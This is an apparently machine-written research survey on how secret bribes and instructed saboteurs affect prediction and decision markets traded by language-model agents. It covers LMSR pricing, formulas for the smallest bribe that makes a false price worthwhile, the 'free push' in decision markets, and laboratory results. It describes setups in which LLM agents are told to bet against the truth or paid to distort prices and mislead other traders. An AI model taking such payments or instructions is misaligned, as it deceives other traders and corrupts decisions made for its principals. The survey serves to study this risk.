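# How Secret Payments to Traders Affect Prediction and Decision Markets Run by Language-Model Agents

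## Prediction markets, decision markets and secret payments

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The price of a contract serves as a forecast. A decision market has a price for each of several options, and the prices determine which option is chosen. Both kinds of market depend on traders having a reason to trade on what they know. Language models can now trade in these markets, which raises the question of how far to trust the prices when someone secretly pays some of the models to push prices in one direction.

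### The contract and its price

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains the standard way to read a prediction market price: if a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at $0.30, the event has a 30% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects the contract to return 40 cents on average, so they buy at 30 cents for an expected gain of 10 cents, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% sells, or buys the opposite contract, which pushes the price down. The price settles when no trader sees a further gain worth taking.

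This reading is only approximate. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, recounts the main dispute. The economist Charles Manski showed that when traders disagree and care only about expected profit, the price gives only a range for their average belief. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's budget. This weighting matters for corruption because a briber who also gives a trader more money to bet with increases that trader's influence on the price. Prices can also be wrong without bribery. A contract worth 60 cents and selling for 50 offers the same ten-cent gain whether it pays out tomorrow or in five years, and few people will tie up money for five years to get it.

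### Three traders with one clue each

Much of the appeal of these markets is that they pool what different people know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested language models on a small example of this. The question is whether a company's profits next quarter will exceed 1 million, and the answer is Yes if sales pass a target in at least two of three countries. Each country has an even chance of passing, and each of three traders privately learns the result for one country.

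Suppose all three countries passed. Trader 1 knows only that country A passed. The answer will be Yes unless both other countries failed, which has a one in four chance, so trader 1 buys until the price reaches 0.75. Trader 2 can infer from this price that country A passed, because trader 1 would have left the price at 0.25 if it had failed. Trader 2 also knows that country B passed, which makes the two passes needed for Yes, and so buys until the price is practically 1. Trader 3 has nothing to add. In harder cases, language models often fail to make this kind of inference.

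### The logarithmic market scoring rule

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers, but in a market of three traders a buyer may find no seller. Galanis therefore used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated market maker devised by the economist Robin Hanson. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula after each trade. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes the LMSR as maintaining a consistent set of probabilities at all times, so the Yes and No prices add up to 1.

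Write q_i for the number of shares in outcome i that the market maker has sold. It keeps a cost function

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b)),

and a trade that takes the totals from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

The constant b is the liquidity parameter, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. The total cost depends only on where the trading starts and ends, as *LOPMM* (2026) notes, so a trader saves nothing by splitting a large order into small ones.

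With b = 100, the value Galanis used, and no shares yet sold, Yes costs 0.50 and the cost function is 100 ln 2, or 69.31. Trader 1 wants to raise the price to 0.75. The price formula gives 0.75 when exp(q_Yes/100) equals 3, so trader 1 must buy 100 ln 3 shares, or about 110. This raises the cost function to 100 ln 4, or 138.63, so trader 1 pays the difference of £69.31. The average price is 63p a share, rising from about 50p for the first to about 75p for the last. If the answer is Yes, the shares pay £109.86 and trader 1 gains £40.55; if it is No, trader 1 loses the £69.31. If trader 1 believes the probability of Yes is 0.75, the expected gain is about £13.

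Trader 1 stops there because the next share would cost slightly more than 75p, and trader 1 estimates that it is worth 75p. Whatever the starting price, a trader who cares only about expected profit in the current round moves the price to their own belief and no further. This property makes the LMSR attractive for gathering honest forecasts.

The market maker funds those gains, so the operator is in effect buying information at a capped price. A price of exactly 1 would take infinitely many shares, so Galanis stops the calculation at 0.99995. To reach that price, trader 2 buys about 880 shares and makes a profit of £29. Together the two traders gain about £69, which is also the most the market maker can lose. With n outcomes and no shares sold at the start, the limit on its loss is b ln n, here 100 ln 2.

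### Decision markets and cancelled trades

Hanson also proposed governing by such prices, a system he named futarchy. In *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise welfare. This estimate compares welfare if the policy is adopted with welfare if it is not, and each figure comes from bets that are cancelled if their condition is not met.

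Wang and Pfeiffer split a decision market into a set of conditional prediction markets, one per option, and a decision rule. One such rule is the MAX rule, which picks the option with the highest predicted chance of a good result. Say a company must choose between two advertising campaigns. Contracts in the first market pay $1 if sales hit a target under campaign A, and contracts in the second pay $1 if sales hit it under campaign B. Trading ends with A at 0.62 and B at 0.55, so the company runs A. The contracts on A pay out according to the sales that follow. The operator cancels every trade on B and returns the money, because nobody will learn how B would have done.

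The contracts can also pay variable amounts instead of settling as yes or no. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) described a decision about bailing out banks in which each token pays $1 for every trillion dollars of national output ten years later. The token for a bailout averages $24.94 and the token against it $26.20, so the banks get no bailout and the market reverses all trades in the bailout token. MetaDAO already runs similar markets for organisations whose members govern them through cryptocurrency tokens. In the example in Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, traders buy and sell PASS and FAIL tokens, and the rule compares their average prices over the trading period against a threshold of 3%.

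Cancelling trades makes the comparison possible, but it also weakens the incentive for honesty. Wang and Pfeiffer note that MAX does not always reward truthful trading, even when nobody has taken a bribe. For example, suppose A is correctly priced at 0.80 and B is at 0.40, but one trader knows that B's real chance is 0.78. Correcting B alone earns the trader nothing, because A still wins and the operator refunds the trades on B. But if the trader also sells A down to 0.70, B wins. The operator then cancels the sale of A, so the trader loses nothing on it and keeps the cheap contracts on B, while the company gets the slightly worse campaign.

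The refund also affects bribes unevenly. A trader paid to get an option rejected recovers the stake if the bribe works, but if a trader is paid to get an option chosen and succeeds, that trader is left holding contracts bought at an inflated price.

### Who counts as corrupted

A side payment is money or some other reward from outside the market that depends on the price or on the decision. A bribe is a side payment that somebody offers in order to corrupt a trader. A paid trader has a side payment that the other traders do not know about, while an honest trader has no reward except profit in the market. (Honest in this sense does not mean truthful, as the trader who sold A shows.)

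A trader who is paid according to the price, at r dollars per unit, maximises expected market profit plus r times the final price, and so always has some reason to push the price a little. If the payment depends on the decision instead, the trader receives a sum B if the favoured option wins and nothing otherwise.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates the second case with a weather forecaster. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the forecast chance of rain is below some threshold, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. If the threshold is 40%, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 35% can get the kickback by reporting 41%. Raising a 5% forecast to 30% earns nothing, because the benefit depends only on which side of the threshold the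 report falls.

The two kinds of payment need different measurements. Payment by price may produce a large price error, the distance between the price and the true outcome or the fully informed probability, without changing which option wins. Payment by decision may change a close decision by moving prices only slightly. That damage shows up in decision accuracy, the share of markets in which the chosen option is the better one, and hardly at all in the average price error.

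The third kind of corrupted participant receives no money. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gave some agents the instruction "Identify the Truth, you MUST bet against it". An instructed adversary like this has no offer to weigh, so such experiments can measure how much harm a given number of saboteurs does, but not whether an agent would accept a bribe or how large the bribe would have to be. No published experiment appears to have offered language-model traders secret payments of different sizes inside a decision market, so much of the available evidence comes from instructed adversaries, simulations and people.

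The effect of an outside interest also depends on whether the other traders know about it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) analysed a participant with an interest outside the market. If everybody knows for certain that the interest exists, then in many cases there is an equilibrium in which the price still absorbs all the information. The interested participant wins the others' trust by making a costly trade, from which they can infer that participant's information. If the others are unsure whether the interest exists, and the interest is large enough, the participant cannot win their trust this way.

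The three-country market shows how misplaced trust can lead honest traders to the wrong answer even when they reason correctly. Suppose countries A and B pass and C fails, so the right answer is Yes. Trader 1 has secretly taken money to lower the price and moves it to 0.25. Trader 2 suspects nothing and concludes that A failed. Knowing that B passed, trader 2 puts the chance of Yes at 0.5 and moves the price there. Trader 3 infers one failure and one pass from these two moves, adds C's failure, and drives the price almost to 0. If C had passed instead, trader 3 would have counted two passes and raised the price to 1, so the same lie does not always make the final price wrong.

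Insider trading, in which a trader uses private information for profit in the market, normally moves the price towards the truth. Maresca cites 1982 laboratory work by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder in which markets spread information from insiders to uninformed traders. A paid trader, by contrast, has a reason to increase the price's error. Insider trading may still be unfair or illegal, and one person can be both an insider and a paid trader.

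Unlike secret payments, price-fixing among sellers needs no outside payer, because sellers who agree to keep prices high take their gain from their customers. Trading programs can do something similar. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which programs that learned to trade by trial and error colluded with one another and made the market less efficient. Such results show that automated traders can coordinate for profit, but not how a trader responds when a third party offers to cover its losses.

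### How a language model trades

AI agents are increasingly active on prediction-market platforms, according to Begin and colleagues, who name Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold as platforms that support algorithmic traders. Galanis notes that in May 2026 the retail broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

A language model turns text into text, so a trading agent needs a surrounding program that describes the market to the model and carries out its reply. In Galanis's experiments three agents trade in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, each starting with £1,000. At every turn the program writes a fresh prompt. It contains

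- the question, the public rules and the agent's private clue
- an explanation of prediction markets and of the LMSR
- an objective: to maximise expected payoff either in this round or over all rounds
- past trades, any public comments and the agent's current holdings
- the price that would result from orders of various sizes, so that the model need not do the arithmetic.

The prompt also includes a warning that some traders may try to manipulate prices. Anyone who reuses the prompt to study bribery should remember that the honest agents have seen this warning.

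The model answers in JSON, a text format that a program can read, giving an action (buy, sell or hold), the contract, the number of shares, a comment for everyone and a private explanation. The program then executes the order. In one published log, trader 1 correctly worked out a belief of 0.75 when the price was 0.50, but then bought 534 shares, about five times the 110 that the formula calls for. In its note, it gave the resulting price as about 0.995 and wrongly described this as still below its belief. It spent about £465 on shares worth about £400 by its own estimate. Nobody had paid trader 1 to buy too many shares, but to an outside observer the trade would look much like manipulation.

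Begin and colleagues left fewer decisions to the model. Each agent receives a question with two possible answers and the current prices, and returns a prediction with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence c exceeds the price p of the predicted answer, a fixed rule spends a fraction c − p of the agent's wealth, up to 95%. For example, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.9 facing a price of 0.5 bets $40. Because the model doesn't choose the size of the bet, a side payment could influence the agent only by changing the answer or confidence it states.

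Maresca's ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trade through an order book instead, where an agent can buy only if another trader takes the other side. Each agent starts with $10,000 and a prompt that sets out the rules, its risk tolerance and its goal of maximising final wealth. In each of ten rounds, the agent gives a probability and lists the orders it wants to place, change or cancel.

The designs also differ in what agents remember, which affects how an experimenter would deliver a bribe. On each call, a model sees only what the program sends it. Maresca's program resends the entire conversation, so a single offer at the start would stay in view to the end. Galanis's program resends the trading record, the public comments and the agent's own private notes, so an offer made only in the first round would be lost unless the agent had written it down.

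## How large a payment must be to change a trader's behaviour

To judge whether a language model resists bribes, an experimenter needs to know how large a bribe would be worth taking. The natural benchmark is a trader who cares only about total winnings, meaning market profit plus any side payment. This trader accepts a bribe whenever it exceeds the market profit lost by doing what the briber asks. Under the LMSR, there is an exact formula for this lost profit.

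### The cost of a false price

Suppose a trader thinks the chance of Yes is p, finds the price already at p, and pushes it up to r. From the LMSR cost function, the trader gains b ln(r/p) if the answer is Yes and loses b ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it is No. Weighting these results by their chances gives an expected loss of

b·KL(p‖r) = b [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when r equals p and grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues use the same expression for the market profit that a trader with an outside interest gives up.

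With b = 100, a trader who pushes the price from 0.40 to 0.60 buys about 81 shares for £40.55, an average of 50p each. If the trader believes the probability is 0.40, they value each share at 40p, so they expect to lose 10p a share, or £8.11 in total.

The formula also applies when a trader arrives with news that the price does not yet reflect. It then gives the difference between the expected profit on an honest trade and the expected result of the false one. In the three-country market, trader 1's honest purchase, which moved the price from 0.50 to 0.75, had an expected gain of £13. Selling until the price fell to 0.25, as if country A had failed, would have had an expected loss of £42. A bribe must therefore exceed £55, which is 100·KL(0.75‖0.25).

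For small price changes, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. Moving the price from 0.40 to 0.50 costs £2.01, and moving it twice as far costs about four times as much. Moving the price towards certainty costs more, so a 20-point move from 0.70 to 0.90 costs £15.37.

Chen and colleagues point out that b scales the traders' payoffs and the market maker's subsidy without changing anyone's incentives inside the market. A payment from outside does not scale with b, so its effect on a bribed trader depends on the ratio of the payment to b. A bribe of £20 in a market with b = 100 has the same effect as one of £200 with b = 1,000, so experiments that report only the cash amount are hard to compare. Raising b is an expensive defence against bribery. To make it cost £1,000 to push the price from 0.40 to 0.60, the operator would have to set b at about 12,300 and accept a possible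 loss of about £8,500.

### Payment by price and payment by decision

From here on, r is the price that the trader leaves behind and B is the payment. If the payer offers B per unit of price, the trader chooses r to maximise B·r − b·KL(p‖r). The slope of the divergence, which Chen and colleagues derive in an appendix, is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)). The trader stops pushing when b times this slope equals B, which gives

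r − p = (B/b)·r(1 − r).

A rate of B = 20 pays the trader 20p for each percentage point the price rises. With b = 100 and a belief of 0.40, the trader does best by moving the price to 0.449. The trader collects about 99p for this rise of about five points and expects to lose about 50p in the market.

The slope is zero at r = p, so a tiny step away from an honest price costs almost nothing, and even the smallest payment has some effect. At B = 1 the effect is about a quarter of a percentage point. An experimenter who pays by price should expect a gradual drift that is hard to see at low rates, so the lack of a visible reaction to a small payment is weak evidence of an agent's integrity.

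The table starts from a price and a belief of 0.40, with b = 100.

| Price after the push | Cash needed | Expected loss | Payment per unit of price that makes this the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | £8.70 | £0.51 | £20 |
| 0.50 | £18.23 | £2.01 | £40 |
| 0.60 | £40.55 | £8.11 | £83 |
| 0.70 | £69.31 | £19.20 | £143 |
| 0.80 | £109.86 | £38.19 | £250 |
| 0.90 | £179.18 | £75.07 | £556 |

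A lump sum for a decision, by contrast, has no effect until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the trader receives B if the price ends above 0.60 and nothing otherwise. The trader either leaves the price at 0.40 or moves it just past 0.60, and moving it becomes worthwhile when B reaches £8.11. An offer of £8 therefore has no effect, while offers of £9 and £900 both move the price by 20 points.

Lump sums are also cheaper for the briber. To raise the price by 0.20 to 0.60 by paying per unit, the briber must offer £83 per unit, which comes to £16.67. A lump sum of slightly more than £8.11 has the same result.

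The payment needed to corrupt a decision depends heavily on how close the trader's estimate is to the threshold that changes it. In Boutilier's example, a weather forecaster gets a kickback if the forecast chance of rain passes 40%. If that forecast were the price in an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader who believed the chance was 35% would need only 53p to push the price to the threshold, while one who believed it was 5% would need £33.

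The switch is this sharp only if the trader is sure that the push will decide the matter. If the push raises the chance of the favoured decision by only 50 percentage points, the lump sum has to be twice as large, or £16.22. Agents with different beliefs, or different estimates of the chance of success, will switch at different amounts. Their average response over many markets can form a smooth curve even though each agent has a threshold, so an experimenter needs to look at individual decisions too.

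Not every outside interest gives a trader a reason to manipulate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a drug company that earns more when flu is widespread. If the company is indifferent to risk and its profit depends on the flu itself rather than the forecast, it gains nothing from a false price. A trader can also have an outside interest without being bribed. Chen and colleagues describe work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami on two markets for related events, in which a trader misleads another in the first market to profit from the mistake in the second.

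### Pushing the price again

The £8.11 covers only one push of the price from 0.40 to 0.60. If honest traders return the price to 0.40, the paid trader has to spend the same amount again to restore it to 0.60. Doing this in every round of a nine-round market would cost an expected £73. If the others bring the price only halfway back, to 0.50, the next push still costs £6.10, because most of the £8.11 comes from the move from 0.50 to 0.60.

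The terms of the bribe partly determine how often the cost recurs. If only the closing price counts, a trader with the last turn pushes the price once and nobody can respond. If the decision depends on average prices over the trading period, as in the MetaDAO example, the paid trader has to keep the price up throughout. In a market with a fixed order of trading, like Galanis's, bribing the third trader can therefore be much cheaper than bribing the first.

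The size of the payment needed also depends on how strongly other traders react. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, where winnings can go to charity. In each of 817 markets, they bet to raise the price by five percentage points, bet to lower it by five, or did nothing. Later traders reversed part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, and those with a matching market on another platform, were harder to move. Manifold's market maker uses a different pricing rule from the LMSR, so the costs above do not carry over exactly. Still, the result suggests that a small price change in a market with few traders may last for weeks without further bets.

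Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the lasting effect of their bets to traders treating the price as evidence. Someone who sees 45% where the price would have been 40% may conclude that others know something, and so correct less than the full five points. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effect lasted because the resulting prices looked plausible, and that a much larger shock might have persuaded fewer people.

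When other traders do believe a false price, a briber in a market with several rounds has to pay to keep the price there as well as to put it there. In the earlier three-country example, A and B had passed, C had failed, and trader 1's lie led trader 3 to drive the price almost to 0. Trader 1 could work out from trader 2's move that B had passed and that the answer was certainly Yes. If there is another round and the price stands at 0.00005, trader 1 can make about £990 by buying Yes all the way back up. A bribe of £55 might therefore buy the lie in round one, but a profit-maximising trader would reverse it in round two. The formula 100·KL(p‖r) gives both amounts, and it comes to about 990 when the trader is certain of Yes and the price is 0.00005.

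### The free push in a decision market

In a decision market, the cost can be zero. In the earlier example of the company choosing between two advertising campaigns, campaign A might have a true chance of success of 0.60 and campaign B 0.50, with both prices correct. A trader with the last turn then sells A down to 0.45.

With b = 100, the trader would expect to lose £4.52 on that sale if it settled. But B now leads, so the company runs B, and the operator cancels all trades on A and returns the £28.77 the trader put up. The company ends up with the worse campaign and the trader has lost nothing, so in principle a bribe of a penny is enough. Buying B until its price passed 0.60 would also make the company choose B, but the trader would expect to lose about £2.04, because trades on the chosen campaign settle.

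Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified the underlying problem in 2010. As Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, recount, they proved that under the MAX rule no symmetric scoring rule makes honest reporting an expert's best policy, and neither does any asymmetric rule from the existing literature. (A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome; the LMSR is a scoring rule that traders share in sequence.)

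The proof works without a bribe. Nobody bribed the trader described earlier, who sold A from 0.80 down to 0.70 so that a correction to B would be profitable. A bribe for B would only have added to a profit the trader could already make.

The push is no longer free if honest traders raise A's price again before the close, because A then wins and the paid trader's sale settles at a loss. Let s be the chance that the push succeeds, and suppose that A would certainly have won without it. For the push from 0.60 to 0.45, the bribe must then exceed £4.52 × (1 − s)/s, which is 50p if the push has a 90% chance of success, £4.52 if it has a 50% chance, and £18 if it has a 20% chance.

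An honest trader who buys A at 0.45, when it is really worth 0.60, can profit only if A finishes ahead of B. Raising A only to 0.48 gets the trader a refund. A trader with £32 to spend can raise it to 0.60 and expect to gain £4.52, provided that a turn remains after the push.

Teschner and colleagues ran online experiments on decision markets with participants who had no stake in the decision beyond their trading profit. Manipulation appeared only when a participant traded alone, could move the prices far enough, and knew that the decision would follow the prices closely. This fits the formula, because a second trader lowers s. But these participants were not offered bribes, and under the formula a large enough bribe would make the push worthwhile at any s above zero. Randomising the decision would also expose the trader to a loss, since A might then be chosen despite its low price.

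### When other traders know about the payment

So far the other traders have taken the paid trader's moves at face value, but Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when they don't. In their main example, a health agency uses a prediction market to decide how much flu vaccine to buy, and one of the traders is a company that sells the vaccine.

The basic setting has two traders, each with a private clue. Alice trades first and has an outside payoff that rises with the final price. Bob trades second and has no outside payoff. Because Bob moves last, he sets the final price at what he thinks is right, so pushing the price higher helps Alice only if it changes what he thinks her clue was.

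In one of their numerical examples, scaled here to b = 100 and a payment of £100 per unit of price, a good clue puts Alice's estimate at 0.64 and a bad clue puts it at 0.54. Whatever Bob's own clue is, the final price will be 0.10 higher if he thinks her clue was good than if he thinks it was bad, which is worth £10 to her. With a bad clue, moving the price to 0.64 costs her only £2.10, so she would do it every time. Bob knows this, so he cannot treat a price of 0.64 as evidence that her clue was good.

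When Alice's clue really is good, she can still convince Bob by pushing the price higher than she would if she were pretending. With a bad clue, the £10 would cover the cost of pushing the price up to 0.747. With a good clue, it covers the cost of pushing it up to 0.827, because a high price is closer to what she believes and so costs her less. She therefore buys until the price reaches 0.747. Bob concludes that her clue must be good, combines it with his own, and sets the correct final price.

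This costs Alice about £2.80 in market profit, which goes to Bob. With a bad clue she trades honestly and loses nothing. In both cases the final price is as accurate as it would have been without the outside interest, so a briber whose payment was public would have wasted the money. But anyone who read the price between the two trades would be misled, because it is 0.747 when Alice's honest estimate is 0.64.

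Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which a degree can identify productive workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as they can earn it more easily than less productive workers can.

The arrangement works only if Alice is willing to push the price at least as high with a good clue as with a bad one. This always holds when the two traders' clues are independent, but Chen and colleagues construct a case in which it fails. In their case, Alice's bad clue usually coincides with a good clue for Bob, and Bob's estimate depends most on what he thinks of her clue when his own is good. She therefore gains far more by feigning a good clue than by revealing a real one. As exceptions to the usual pairing of clues become rarer, the highest price to which she would push the market approaches 0.63 with a bad clue and falls towards zero with a good one. Alice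 with a good clue will not push the price high enough to rule out that she is bluffing with a bad one, so some information is bound to be lost.

Traders may not settle on the costly signal even when it is available. The same game can also have equilibria in which Alice leaves the same price after either clue and Bob learns little or nothing from her. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the informative equilibrium is more natural, for example that Alice earns more from it under certain conditions. But the theory does not rule out the others, and whether language models would reach the informative one would have to be tested by experiment.

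The result changes when Bob knows only the probability that Alice has the outside payoff, not whether she has it. An unpaid Alice with a good clue moves the price to 0.64, and a paid Alice with a bad clue can now imitate her. Chen and colleagues prove that if the payment is large enough to make this worthwhile, no equilibrium separates the two, however small the probability of a payment. Bob has to discount every move to 0.64, so unpaid traders with good clues also lose influence.

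In the example above, pretending costs Alice £2.10 and raises the final price by 0.10, so it is worthwhile only if she is paid more than £21 per unit of price. Below that rate, she does better by trading honestly, and the secret payment does no harm. A payment per unit of price therefore produces a threshold when an honest trader moves after the paid one, whereas a paid trader who moves last responds smoothly as the rate rises. An experimenter has to decide which prediction applies before interpreting how an agent responds to different rates.

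Bob does worse if he never considers that there might be a payment. He then accepts 0.64 as an honest price and leaves the final price ten points too high. Chen and colleagues assume that Bob knows the probability of a payment, but a language model may not reason that way. Galanis's prompt includes a warning to agents about manipulators, but no probability that one is present.

The extreme case is a manipulator who will accept any loss in the market. Huang and Shoham analysed this case for a single round of trading in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They found that the manipulator pretends to have received one of the most favourable clues, chosen at random, rather than pushing the price as close to 1 as possible. An absurdly high price would reveal the manipulation, and if the manipulator always imitated the same well-informed trader, the others would learn to discount that move.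 Very large bribes may therefore produce trades that look quite ordinary.

### Manipulators as a reward for informed traders

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can be good for prediction markets. It adapts the economist Albert Kyle's theory of financial markets, in which some people trade on information, others trade for unrelated reasons, and those who set the price see only the combined orders. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who has a target price, unknown to the other traders, and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the market price's distance from that target.

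They found that a manipulator's average target has no effect on prices, because other traders allow for it. If traders expect a manipulator to buy about 50 shares, they discount 50 shares' worth of buying, so the price ends up too high only if the manipulator buys more than that, and too low if the manipulator buys less. They also found that more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because informed traders earn more by trading against mistakes, so more people become informed.

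In *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that manipulators are in effect noise traders, people whose trades have nothing to do with what the asset is worth, and that markets with more noise attract more people who study the question. He expects a real-money market to become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate it, if almost anyone can trade.

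In the LMSR example, when a paid trader pushes a price from 0.40 to 0.60, a trader who knows the true chance can expect to gain £8.11 by pushing it back, which is exactly what the paid trader expects to lose. Suppose that finding out the true chance costs £5 in time or data. If everyone knows that somebody has pushed the price, the research is worth doing. If traders think there is only a one in ten chance of such a push, the prospect adds 81p to the value of the research, which is too little to justify it on its own.

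A secret bribe therefore undermines the assumption that the argument starts from. Hanson and Oprea's traders are unsure what the manipulator wants, but they know that one may be present and correctly estimate the average target. Traders who assume that nobody has taken money don't expect any manipulation, so they discount none of it.

Hanson and Oprea's argument also requires traders who can gather more information. In Galanis's experiments, each agent receives one clue and cannot buy another. The agents can correct a false price with what they already know, but a bribe cannot bring new information into the market. Failing to find Hanson and Oprea's effect in such experiments would therefore not count against their theory.

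The 2004 version of Hanson and Oprea's work, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they will take any bet with a positive expected profit. Bayesian Investor's post *manipulating futures markets* (2004) called the theoretical argument unconvincing for this reason. A reply to the post defended the assumption for thin markets, where people trade amounts much smaller than their wealth.

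In an LMSR market, treating traders as risk-neutral is reasonable in some cases but not others, depending on their wealth. Suppose an honest trader believes 0.40, finds the price at 0.60 and has logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. With £1,000 and b = 100, this trader brings the price back to about 0.42, close to the 0.40 that a risk-neutral trader would reach. With £100, the same trader stops at about 0.50, correcting only half of the distortion. Risk neutrality is therefore a reasonable assumption for Galanis's agents, who have £1,000 each, but it would not be in a market with a larger b or poorer agents.

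Finally, the theory concerns average accuracy, whereas a briber may care about one decision. Errors that cancel out over a hundred markets can still produce the wrong decision in any market where the choice is close. The theory's quadratic preference also describes a manipulator who always wants the price a little nearer the target, which resembles payment by price. A trader with a lump sum at stake instead puts all the effort into the few markets where a small push changes the result. Honest traders can also run out of money before the manipulator does. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reported that well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's accuracy in the laboratory.

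## What interested traders did in markets of people

The calculations so far assume that traders work out their own interests correctly. Economists have also given real people, mostly students in laboratories, a reason to want a false price. In the first experiments, prices stayed about as accurate as before, but in later ones, with different incentives, they became much less accurate.

### A bonus for high prices

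Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran the first laboratory test, published in 2006 as *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*. They borrowed a design from Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder in which a share pays one of three amounts. Half the traders learn one amount it will not pay and the other half learn the other, so together they can work out the payout, but no trader can do so alone. Twelve people traded through an electronic order book, and some earned a bonus that rose with the median transaction price.

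These manipulators did not make prices less accurate. Deck and colleagues, who later ran a rival experiment, report the explanation that the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it. The terms of the bonus also made manipulation hard. To raise the median price, traders have to keep the price high for about half of all trades. And when several people gain from a high price, each would rather let the others pay to raise it, as Hanson, Oprea and Porter themselves pointed out.

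Prices may also have had little accuracy to lose. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that an attempt to replicate Plott and Sunder's findings with many more observations largely failed. If prices in this kind of market reflect traders' clues poorly even without manipulation, finding that manipulation did no further harm is weak evidence that markets resist it.

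In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter, Hanson and others then added observers who could not trade but watched the market and guessed whether a share was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators had a common target and earned, on top of their trading profits, a bonus that grew with the percentage of observers who guessed it. They tried to move prices, but there was no evidence that the observers' guesses became less accurate. However, a yes-or-no guess can stay the same even when the price is distorted. If manipulators had pushed a price from 90 down to 60, a sensible observer would still have guessed 100.

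### A manipulator with nothing to lose

Deck and colleagues tried to design an experiment in which manipulation was as likely as possible to succeed. Eight students at Chapman University traded a share worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two times in three. Each extra clue for one outcome doubles the odds of that outcome, so six clues for 100 and two for 0 make the odds 16 to 1 in favor of 100 and the fair price 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units of money between the two outcomes, under a payoff rule that rewarded them for revealing how confident they were.

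In 16 of the 20 periods of the manipulation session, a manipulator joined the eight traders. The manipulator knew the true value, held a third of all the cash and was paid only for the forecasters' mistakes. The payment for a period was $6.25 if the forecasters put an average of 50 units on the wrong outcome and $12.50 if they put all 100 there. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active but not when.

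The correlation between the average price and the fair price was 0.69 without manipulators, 0.59 in a session where the ordinary traders had the extra cash themselves, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. In the session with manipulators, forecasters with earlier experience of the experiment did no better than chance, and the novices' bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they would have done better to ignore the market.

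Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, however, and the manipulators' own trades can't explain all of the difference between sessions. In the four periods of the manipulation session when no manipulator was active, the clues justified prices of 94, 80, 6 and 98, but the average prices were 56, 63, 56 and 61. The traders may have distrusted one another's orders because a manipulator might have been present, or this group may simply have been bad at the task. Four periods are too few to tell.

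The manipulators mostly moved the price closer to 50, making it less informative, and seldom moved it to the wrong side of 50. The average price was about 8 points from 50 when a manipulator was active and about 16 points otherwise. Of the last four manipulators, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it flat. The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their periods, partly because they knew what the share was worth. The expected loss calculated earlier was therefore no deterrent, even in principle.

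The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers in the order book, and the balance between bids and offers still gave some indication of the true value. The forecasters who earned most in that session relied on this balance and ignored prices. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, likewise found that forecasters did better when they could watch every bid, offer and trade than when they saw only a summary of prices. An LMSR market has no queue of unfilled orders, so traders there cannot use this signal.

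### Why the results differ

Deck and colleagues changed several things at once. Their manipulator acted alone, and so could not leave the cost to someone else. The other traders could not tell in advance which way the manipulator would push. The manipulators had all been among the better earners in an earlier session, and they faced beginners. Most importantly, trading losses did not reduce the manipulator's pay, whereas Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators had to set their losses against the bonus. In the earlier calculation, this is equivalent to a payment so large that b·KL(p‖r) no longer matters.

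A third experiment helps to narrow down the explanation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, kept close to the 2006 design, with 12 traders and a share worth 20, 40 or 80. In half the periods of one treatment, the program secretly made one trader, chosen at random, a manipulator. The others knew that this would happen in some periods but not when or to whom. The manipulator's payoff was

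15 × (closing price − median price) + 250,

so a final trade ten units above the median added 150 units. An ordinary trader's starting cash and shares were worth about 387 units on average.

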